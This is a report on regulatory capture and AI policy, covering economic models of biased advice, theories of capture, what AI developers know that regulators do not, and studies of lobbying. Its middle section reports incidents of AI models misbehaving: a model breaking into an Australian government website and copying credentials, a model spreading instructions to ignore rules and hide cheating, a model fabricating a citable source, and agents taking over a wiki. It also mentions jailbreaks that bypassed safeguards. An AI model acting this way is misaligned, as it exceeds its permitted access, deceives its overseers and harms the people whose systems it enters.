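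In a simple version, a regulator chooses how permissive a rule should be, from 0 (strictest) to 1 (laxest). The right choice is the true safe level, θ. The firm knows θ, while the regulator knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The firm can send any message without penalty, and the regulator, who cannot check it, then sets the rule, y. The regulator's loss is (y − θ)², so large errors matter far more than small ones. The firm's loss is (y − θ − b)², where b is its bias, or how much laxer it wants the rule to be than the regulator does. Both sides know b, which is 0.05 here.

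The regulator cannot trust any precise number the firm reports, because the firm has an incentive to exaggerate. If the regulator believed every report, a firm with a true level of 0.40 would report 0.45. If the regulator then subtracted 0.05 from every report, the firm would add 0.10, and each further correction would lead to a larger exaggeration.

Vague messages can be credible because exaggerating would then lead to a much laxer rule, possibly laxer than the firm wants. If the firm says only which of several ranges θ falls into, the regulator's best response is to set the rule at the middle of that range. At the boundary between two ranges, the firm must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise firms near the boundary would send the wrong one. The firm's preferred rule at a boundary a is a + b, so a + b must lie halfway between the rules for the two ranges. It follows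 that each range must be 4b wider than the one below it.

With b = 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the one below it. If there are three ranges and the lowest has width w, then w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, which gives w = 0.133. The cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467.

| The firm's message | True safe level | Regulator's rule | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strict" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
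| "Moderate" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| "Lax" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 | 0.267 |

To check the first cut-off, take a firm with a true level of 0.133. It would like a rule of 0.183. Reporting "strict" would give it 0.067 and reporting "moderate" would give it 0.300, each 0.117 away from what it wants. A firm with a slightly lower true level prefers "strict" and one with a slightly higher level prefers "moderate", so both report truthfully.

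A fourth message is impossible, because the four widths would add up to 4w + 1.2, which can equal 1 only if w is negative. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) restates the general formula, which puts the nth of N − 1 cut-offs at n/N − 2n(N − n)b. Four messages are possible only if the bias is below about 0.042, and two only if it is below 0.25. At 0.25 or above, the firm can say nothing credible.

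If the regulator learned nothing, it would set the rule at 0.5, and its expected squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. With three messages, the expected squared error is the sum of the cubed interval widths divided by 12, or 0.016. Advice from a known, mildly biased expert therefore removes about four-fifths of the error.

The firm's advice is most precise where it goes against the firm's interest. "Strict" covers a range of only 0.133, while "lax" covers more than half the scale. A regulator therefore learns much more from a developer's admission that its product needs tight limits than from its reassurance.

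The regulator in this model is also right on average, because it allows for the firm's bias. Its rules are too strict about as much as they are too lax, and the average rule equals the average safe level, 0.5. But the individual rules are imprecise, which hurts the firm too. Its expected loss is 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could guarantee that it would tell the truth, so such a firm has a reason to want someone to check its claims.

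With the same bias, less informative outcomes are also possible. The two sides could settle on two messages, which leaves an error of 0.023, or the regulator could ignore the firm, so the firm would have no reason to say anything meaningful. Dean (2017) notes in *Cheap Talk* that the words themselves do not matter, and that the firm could use the names of football teams if both sides understood the code. Both sides prefer the three-message outcome, but distrust can keep them from reaching it.

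A regulator can do better by handing over part of the decision. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk* that the best way for the regulator to do this is to let the firm choose any rule up to a cap of 1 − b, here 0.95. The firm then picks the safe level plus 0.05 nearly every time, and the regulator's expected error falls to 0.0023, about a seventh of the error with three messages. Even at a bias of 0.25, where talk is worthless, a cap of 0.75 halves the error. The gain disappears when the bias reaches 0.5.

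This is a theoretical argument for supervised self-regulation, but it depends on two strong assumptions. To set the cap, the regulator must know how biased the firm is. It must also keep its promise not to intervene, even though the firm's choice reveals the true safe level and the regulator would then like to tighten the rule by 0.05. A firm that expected the regulator to break this promise would stop choosing honestly.

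### Rival advisers and checkable claims

Consulting more firms from the same industry may not help. Krishna and Morgan added a second expert who knows exactly what the first one knows, and had the two speak publicly, one after the other. If both want a laxer rule than the regulator does, consulting the more biased one adds nothing. In one of their examples, consulting only the less biased expert leaves an expected error of 0.0083, while the smallest error they found when both experts' messages affect the decision is 0.0247. Agreement among the members of a trade association is weak evidence for the same reason. But real companies know different things, so an association that pools their test results may supply facts that no single member has, a benefit the model leaves out.

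The result changes a lot when the regulator also hears from an adviser with the opposite bias. Suppose a safety campaigner who wants a stricter rule than the regulator does recommends a level first, and the firm can then object. The regulator follows the campaigner unless the firm proposes a level at least 2b, or 0.10, higher, in which case it follows the firm. If the true safe level is 0.50 and the campaigner says so, the firm gains nothing by objecting. It wants 0.55, and the lowest level it could get by objecting, 0.60, is just as far from that as 0.50. If the campaigner says 0.45 instead, the firm objects and gets the 0.55 it wants, so the campaigner ends up with a laxer rule than if it had been honest.

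The regulator therefore learns the exact truth whenever the safe level is below 1 − 2b, which is 0.90 here. Its expected error falls from 0.016 to less than 0.0001. This holds however strict the campaigner is, provided that the firm's bias is below 0.5 and the firm speaks last. If both advisers are extremists, with biases of 0.5 or more in opposite directions, the regulator learns nothing. The order of speaking can also matter a great deal. In an example with biases of one third and one half in opposite directions, the regulator learns the truth across one third of the scale when the milder adviser speaks last, and nothing when the extremist does.

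Regulators can also learn more from biased advisers when a rule has several parts, as most do. Wolitzky describes a result by the economist Marco Battaglini for policies with at least two dimensions, such as how much testing to require and how much to publish. If two advisers' biases point in different directions, the regulator can ask each only about the combination of choices in which that adviser has no stake, then work out the full answer from the two replies. Later work showed that this method fails when some combinations of policies are impossible, because an adviser's answer about one part then limits what the regulator can do about another.

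Checkable claims work differently because the firm can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Suppose the regulator sets a rule of 0.25 whenever a firm stays silent. Any firm with a true level above 0.25, such as 0.40, will show its evidence to get a higher rule. Only firms at or below 0.25 then stay silent, so the regulator lowers its guess about silent firms, and more of them gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If it continues to the end, the regulator assumes that a silent firm has the lowest possible level, and every firm discloses.

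Unravelling requires the regulator to know that the evidence exists. If a developer can plausibly say it never ran a test, the regulator can't infer from its silence that the result was bad. Often a firm can lie, but lying may bring a fine or damage its reputation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) finds that these costs can make the firm's messages more informative.

### Influence without a bargain

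In the models described so far, firms and officials know what they want and act on it. Other scholars have described influence that can occur without a deal and perhaps without a plan. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) group several of these mechanisms under cultural capture and information capture in a framework for AI policy.

The legal scholar James Kwak (2013), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American financial regulators had accepted so much of the banks' worldview before 2008. He proposed that officials are more open to people they regard as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they meet socially. An official who studied with an AI lab's policy staff and admires its engineers may find its arguments more convincing than the same arguments from a stranger. Kwak expected this to matter most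 where the evidence is ambiguous, because officials then need some other reason to prefer one view. The idea is hard to test, since an official may agree with a firm because the firm is right.

Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that a firm can gain influence over an agency by sending it too much information. American courts can strike down a rule if the agency has left significant comments unanswered, and nothing limits how much a commenter may send. A firm with a large legal and technical staff can therefore submit thousands of pages, and the agency has to work through all of them. Public-interest groups cannot keep up, so they drop out. The agency ends up arguing only with the industry, in the industry's terms, even if every page it receives is accurate. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the firm has influence because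 it reveals too little.

Nolan McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, examined issues so complicated that most of the relevant expertise sits in the industry. On these issues, legislators cannot judge the agency's work, and the agency cannot judge the firms' claims without the firms' help. McCarty predicted that rules would lean further towards the industry as issues became more complex, unless the agency's own capacity kept pace. Legislators who foresee this may prefer to leave a complex industry unregulated.

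### What counts as proof of capture

Critics often infer capture from a result they dislike. Carpenter and the historian David Moss (2013), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, asked for three things before anyone makes the charge:

1. an account of what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to refute it
2. evidence that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted
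3. evidence that the industry intended the change and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Suppose a draft law covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations and the final version covered only those above 10^26. The critic could easily document the change, but would also have to argue that models between the two thresholds are dangerous enough to justify the cost of covering them. The critic would then have to show that developers pressed for the change and that legislators made it because of that pressure, rather than because government scientists had given the same advice.

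The first requirement is particularly hard to meet in AI policy. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked specialists what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve. The answers included 14 goals, among them harm prevention, innovation and privacy. A rule that serves one of these goals may set back another, so honest critics can disagree about whether the rule departs from the public interest.

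Kwak's concept of cultural capture fits the third requirement poorly. If an official adopts a laboratory's assumptions after years of friendly contact, there may be no intent to prove. Carpenter and Moss's standard, read strictly, would exclude such cases. Without some test of intent, however, almost any agreement between officials and firms could count as capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguished weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a different rule and agency. Most evidence of industry influence, even when sound, supports a claim of weak capture at most, which is a reason to repair a rule rather than abolish it.

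They distinguish corrosive capture, in which firms weaken the rules that apply to them, from entry-barrier capture, in which rules protect established firms from new competitors. Stigler's theory mostly describes entry-barrier capture, which economists treated as the normal form for decades. Carpenter argued that corrosive capture deserved at least as much attention. The two call for opposite remedies. Repealing a rule removes the protection that established firms gain from entry-barrier capture, but in corrosive capture it gives firms what they wanted.

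Who supports a rule should also depend on whether large companies want an entry barrier or weaker rules. A compliance programme that costs $5 million takes 0.05 percent of a company's revenue if it has sales of $10 billion, and 10 percent if it has sales of $50 million. If large companies want an entry barrier, they should support the requirement while small rivals oppose it. If they want weaker rules, small firms should mostly be on their side. This is harder to test with AI laws that apply only above a high training threshold, because they exempt most small developers. The companies most likely to complain of a barrier are those just below or just above the threshold.

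### Telling the models apart

The models overlap, and more than one can be true of the same industry, but they differ in some of their predictions about what an investigator would find.

| Model | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler | Compact industries win protection from new rivals | Lasting rules that cut established firms' profits and benefit no organised group |
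| Peltzman | Rules split the gains and shift with the political weight of each side | Rules that stay the same when consumers or producers gain political strength |
| Yandle | Moral and commercial supporters back the same rule, and the details suit the commercial side | Details that cost the commercial supporters money |
| Laffont and Tirole | Legislators limit officials' discretion where hiding evidence would pay | Wide discretion, high stakes and weak rewards for reporting, yet officials publish damaging findings |
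| Hall and Deardorff | Lobbyists help allies, who work harder for the same positions | Lobbyists concentrate on opponents and change their votes |
| Crawford and Sobel | Firms' uncheckable advice is vague, and rules are imprecise but not lax on average | Rules that are consistently too lax |
| Kwak, Wagner and McCarty | Industry views prevail most on complex issues and in thinly staffed agencies | Equal influence on simple issues and in well-staffed agencies |

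Counting meetings will not reveal much about how lobbying works. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to visit their allies, and Crawford and Sobel's model predicts the same, since firms can convey more to officials whose aims are close to their own. An investigator would have to find out whether the meetings changed what the officials wanted to do, or only how much work they did on it.

Changes in an agency's resources would be more informative. If an agency hires its own engineers, McCarty's model and Crawford and Sobel's both predict that industry influence will fall, because the agency no longer needs the firm's account. Stigler expected such reforms to achieve little, because he thought that only a change in an agency's political support would change its behaviour. On his theory, the new engineers would end up serving the same interests as before. Kwak's argument implies that influence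 may fall less if the engineers come from the industry, because they may bring its assumptions with them.

Another useful test would be whether the outcome of a consultation changes when a well-informed opponent joins it. In Krishna and Morgan's model, such an adviser can change the outcome greatly even without votes or money, whereas Stigler's theory implies that a critic without them would make almost no difference.

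The advice models also assume that the firm knows the right answer. That assumption is reasonable for a refinery's costs but more doubtful for a new AI system. If a developer cannot tell whether its next system is dangerous, a regulator cannot learn the answer from it by consulting a rival adviser or penalizing lies.

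## What AI developers know that regulators do not, and the case for their expertise

An AI developer can hold the records of what its systems did and still not know what happened. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model got into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics website, ran commands there and copied internal files and credentials. OpenAI noticed in mid-August, while searching old training activity for problems, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Australia's government first heard of it on 10 September, through an email to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to CBS News' *Australia says rogue OpenAI model hacked into its healthcare system*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI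 apologised and said it had found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

For two months, neither OpenAI nor the government knew about the breach. But OpenAI could have searched its training logs in June, which the government had no way to do.

### What only a developer can observe

Regulators cannot test a model that they do not know exists. The model in the Australian case was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. On 16 September the company published six more reports of unexpected behaviour that only it was in a position to see, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will disclose such cases. In one, an unreleased model passed on instructions during training to ignore OpenAI's rules and hide cheating, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents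 after Hugging Face breach*. In another, from October 2025, a model could not find a source for an answer, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and cited that, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Developers also know how they trained a model, including the data, the methods and the amount of computation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, does not receive this information, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says on its website that it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, so companies presumably share some but not all of their methods. Outsiders can therefore only estimate the number of training operations that the legal thresholds are based on.

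A developer also sees how people attack its models in practice. Outsiders can discover a jailbreak, but they need the company's usage logs to tell whether ten people or ten thousand have used it. This advantage largely disappears with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer often cannot monitor how people use them.

### What testing can reveal

Outside testers can learn a great deal about what a model does, sometimes before its developer does. In an answer to Parliament in March 2026, the British AI minister said the institute had found "a large number" of weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed before release (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Two months later, The Star reported that testers had bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips.

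Testing can also show how safeguards change over time. The institute's researchers needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, about 40 times as long, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

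Sometimes testers can publish a weakness without the developer's agreement. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, quoted the finding in a letter to the commerce secretary. It is unclear whether Moonshot already knew of the weakness or had told anyone, so the testers may not have exposed a secret. Secrets have mostly come out through journalists and other third parties.

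Technical evidence from developers and testers cannot determine which risks the public should accept. Suppose a developer finds that a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure, and testers confirm it. The developer's engineers can explain how the company measured this and what a safeguard would cost, but they have no special authority on whether the benefits of releasing the model justify the risk. The same limit applies to decisions about open-weight models in general. In 2025, the policy researcher Dean Ball thought their benefits probably outweighed the added risk, but he called the choice a matter of "both technocracy and politics".

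### The case for involving developers

Wei and colleagues worry about regulatory capture but still call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable", especially when it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing.

Ball (2025) makes the practical argument in more detail in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. One of his main points is that legal thresholds go out of date quickly. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 percent a year. Taken literally, this means a developer can get the same result a year later with a fifth of the computation. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, twice California's threshold, could then be matched with 4 × 10^25, well below the threshold. Over the same year, more companies could afford to train models above the threshold, including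 smaller ones that might struggle to comply. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and burden companies that are no longer near the frontier.

Developers can also change how they make models. Many thresholds failed to capture the first "reasoning" models, which companies made by giving an existing model a long extra stage of training by trial and reward, though Ball considered these models plainly at the frontier. He also noted that companies adjust their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say which version a testing rule covers.

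An engineer from an AI developer could point out problems with a rule while it is still in draft, whereas an agency without engineers might discover them only after the rule takes effect. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to ask developers whether a rule will work, but less reason to expect a full answer. The staff building reasoning models were best placed to warn legislators about them, and they had commercial reasons to keep quiet.

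Ball proposes regulating the company rather than the model. The rules would then cover a developer's research practices, its security, and every model it makes, including those for internal use. They would apply to the model that broke into the Australian website, which a law that took effect only on public release would not cover.

Another reason to involve developers collectively is to share information about threats and safeguards. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and companies waste scarce computing power when they duplicate each other's research on safeguards. But competitors that exchange information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so Ball argues that a third party has to mediate, either a government or a private governance body. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement partly fills this role, though the competitors govern the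 Forum themselves.

Finally, companies may follow rules more willingly, and reveal more, if they get something in return. Under Ball's proposal, a government would license several private bodies to certify developers that chose to join. To be certified, a developer would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands. In exchange, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it for compensation under tort law. For example, if a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could pursue the fraudster but not the developer.

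This gives developers a reason to open their records, which ordinary consultation does not. It also shifts some of the losses from misuse onto victims, so the public gains only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. A developer that expected to fail certification could stay out. Because the private bodies would compete for developers' business, they might offer easy terms, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

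### What governments can do for themselves

How much regulators need developers depends partly on what governments can find out for themselves. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a public body that tests frontier models, but the American one is much smaller, even though most of the leading developers are American. The American body, CAISI, is part of NIST, and in 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

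| | CAISI / CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million in fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with a loan | £66 million, about $88 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 100 technical staff |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
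| Publication | Restricted from June 2026 | Publishes research but keeps much private |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Estimates of the funding gap between CAISI and the British institute differ mainly in whether they count a two-year, $10 million loan to CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only CAISI's yearly $10 million and puts its budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of the loan and finds that the British institute has almost six times as much as CAISI.

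CAISI's funding has stayed at $10 million a year for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists the current figure as $11 million and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 as $28 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the need is closer to $100 million. The British government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

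On a small budget, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements that day with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that its testers can measure what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Ordinary outsiders rarely get such access to closed models.

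The public now learns less from this work. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. An executive order of 2 June also assigned the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. Some results have still come out, including the Kimi K3 findings in July. In October Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry test it had developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

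CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April, and his successor resigned in July. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that CAISI could soften findings the industry dislikes, while supporters think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money.

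CAISI had little influence in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer found that the results barely affected the decision. Its official mission is also hard to reconcile with independence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

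### Objections to the case

Developers choose what to disclose. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials knew and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company was the best judge of what its agents had done, but whether to tell the public was not a technical question. Under OpenAI's new framework, its own senior safety staff decide which cases to investigate. OpenAI described the six cases it published as an initial set, not a full account, so outsiders cannot use them to estimate how often such cases occur.

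Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have reported incidents months late. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing evidence against itself, and it has said it wants common disclosure standards across the industry. Until such standards exist, regulators can infer little when a company reports no incidents.

Governments can also hire or consult people who understand AI without asking the companies that now sell it. Those who argue for industry expertise tend to overlook this because they treat experts and companies as the same people. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also came from industry. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at CAISI, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Academics have expertise too. A group in Italy recently got a model to give bomb-making instructions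 by phrasing their requests as poetry.

They still draw on a small pool. The British institute pays most staff up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions from AI companies. People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his Anthropic shares after he joined, but selling shares would not remove the cultural influence that Kwak described.

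Regulators' dependence on developers is also partly a result of political choices. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that no American public body has the deep technical and legal capacity that AI rules assume, because Congress spent decades passing narrow laws instead of building one. The comparison with Britain partly supports them, since Britain built a much larger testing body than CAISI despite having no major AI developer of its own. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models include several weaknesses discovered by the British body and none discovered by CAISI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, which suggests that developers don't always want an ignorant regulator, though a better-funded tester with no power over releases is not much of a threat to them.

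Money does not guarantee access, however. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model. By September no organisation outside the United States had access to its successor, Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By 12 October the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan, the AI minister, admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms have also promised the government £200 million in credits for using their models alongside its planned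 biosecurity laboratory, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*.

More testers would not have caught the Australian breach either, because it happened inside a company's own training. To catch such events, a government must legally require developers to look for them and report them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that Britain plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Officials will have to decide what counts as a near miss during a training run, and will probably have to ask the developers.

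## Does lobbying change rules? Statistical studies and experiments from other fields

Officials who depend on developers for facts can still refuse what the developers want. To find out how often they refuse, researchers have studied meetings, lobbyists' fees and draft rules, mostly in older fields such as transport, chemicals and tobacco. They have fairly good evidence that money and personal ties help people gain access to officials. The evidence that access changes the rules is weaker and comes mainly from the stages of policymaking that are documented.

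### Why influence is hard to measure

Researchers can't tell what lobbying achieved unless they know what officials would have done without it. Suppose a company donates to ten legislators and nine vote its way. The money may have changed nothing if the company chose people who already agreed with it, or nearly every vote if it chose people who were leaning against it. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) cites a 2003 survey of campaign finance research, which found that more than three-quarters of it was inconclusive or pointed to the opposite of the expected effect.

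Lobbying that succeeds early is even harder to see. Suppose companies persuade an agency to drop the four strictest of ten rules it is considering before it publishes anything. The agency then publishes the other six and adjusts them slightly after public comment. A researcher who compares the six drafts with the final rules will conclude that industry had little effect, although it defeated the four rules it cared about most.

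Comparing a company's requests with the final text can also exaggerate its influence, because officials may have made the same change for other reasons.

### Getting a meeting

Kalla and Broockman used random assignment to get around the problem of who donates to whom. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal political organisation, asked 191 offices in the House of Representatives, all of one party, to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns. In otherwise identical emails, the organisation told 64 randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors and told the other 127 only that they were constituents.

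| Who agreed to meet the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor label made little difference to whether an office granted a meeting, and chance could easily explain that gap. But offices that knew about the donations were much more likely to offer a meeting with the member or chief of staff, with 8 of 64 doing so compared with 3 of the other 127. Because these numbers are small, the true ratio could be well above or below the fivefold one in the table, though chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

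Kalla and Broockman could not tell why offices reacted this way. Staff may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue. The experiment also showed almost nothing about policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups.

Donors do not seem to have this advantage everywhere. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials* (Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez) tested how municipalities in five US states responded to public records requests and found no evidence that donors got better responses. A town clerk who answers records requests has less reason to court donors than a member of Congress does, which may explain the difference.

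### What clients pay lobbyists for

Lobbyists say that clients hire them for their knowledge, and critics say it is for their contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by using reports from 1998 to 2008 to track former congressional staff who had become lobbyists, and measuring how their revenue changed when the politician they had once worked for left office. About half of these departures were voluntary retirements, and most of the rest were election defeats.

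When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by an average of 24 percent, compared with similar lobbyists whose former employers stayed. The drop came within six months, and revenue was still about 20 percent lower three years later. A typical lobbyist in the study lost about $182,000 a year in contracts. The lobbyists would still have had their knowledge of policy and Senate procedure after six months, so the drop is good evidence that clients had been paying for the connection.

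The size of the loss also depended on the senator's power. Lobbyists lost 36 percent if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31 percent if the senator had sat on Appropriations, but there was no clear loss if the senator had sat on neither. Among lobbyists tied to House members, the average loss was too small to distinguish from zero, but those tied to members of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee lost 35 percent.

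The Senate result rests on only 88 lobbyists. The dollar figure counts a contract's full value for every lobbyist named on it, so it does not measure lost pay. Clients evidently expected something from these connections, but Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had no direct evidence that they got it.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know*, estimated the monetary value of lobbyists' contacts and expertise. They assembled records on about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008, and counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues.

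Lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they were connected to from issue to issue. If a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, those lobbyists became more likely to take up defence work. In about 191,000 reports filed by outside lobbying firms, fees were 8 to 10 percent higher when the team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3 to 5 percent higher when it included a relevant specialist. The average report was worth $63,200, so a connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300.

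Expertise still mattered somewhat. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26 percent of specialists belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17 percent of non-specialists. Politicians seem more willing to deal with opponents who know a subject well, as Krishna and Morgan's theory of rival advisers predicts. But specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6 percent of the average politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59.1 percent.

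"Specialist" here means someone who lobbies on few subjects, not someone with scientific training. Bertrand and colleagues noticed that large lobbying firms employed few people with technical backgrounds, even when the firms worked on biotechnology or nuclear energy. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how officials treat a company's own engineers.

### Comments on draft rules

Agency rules are easier to study than statutes because agencies publish the draft, the comments and the final text. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that comments from business had an important influence on the final rules and that other comments did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

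Earlier researchers had found little sign of such a bias, and later work suggests that it depends on which other parts of government pay attention to a rule. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), Susan Yackee studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups. The groups had less influence when Congress paid attention to a rule, but attention from the president did not have this effect.

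Shapiro's *When Will They Listen* examines how often agencies act on comments about rules with a large economic impact. Agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. More than half of the requests to clarify wording succeeded, while requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. Legal objections drew the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy.

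Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies did this to build a record that would stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

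Agencies have good reason to cite comments because they must respond to significant ones. The Supreme Court recast this as a procedural duty about a decade ago, according to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the Yale Law Journal. An agency may therefore cite a company's comment mainly to protect the rule from a legal challenge by that company, so counting citations will overstate influence.

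Love's figure is compatible with a bias towards business. Suppose an agency cites 90 comments from companies and 30 from everyone else, and changes the text in response to a third of each. Companies get 30 changes and everyone else gets 10, even though both groups have the same success rate and most comments fail. Counts like these also treat all changes alike, so moving a deadline by a month counts the same as deleting a testing requirement.

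Companies supply much of the detail that agencies work with. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes research by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters on 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments. The article treats this as evidence of bias, but companies know most about their own plants and would probably write most of the detailed comments even if the agency were neutral.

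In a 2024 survey of 115 former EPA regulators, which Tran and colleagues also cite, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The survey does not show that such comments changed any rule, but it is consistent with research that found little measurable effect from mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send nearly identical letters.

A detailed comment can still rest on poor evidence. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017) compared the sources cited in comments on the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) tobacco rules. Opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on work that had not been peer reviewed or whose authors had a conflict of interest. The study does not show whether FDA staff believed these sources.

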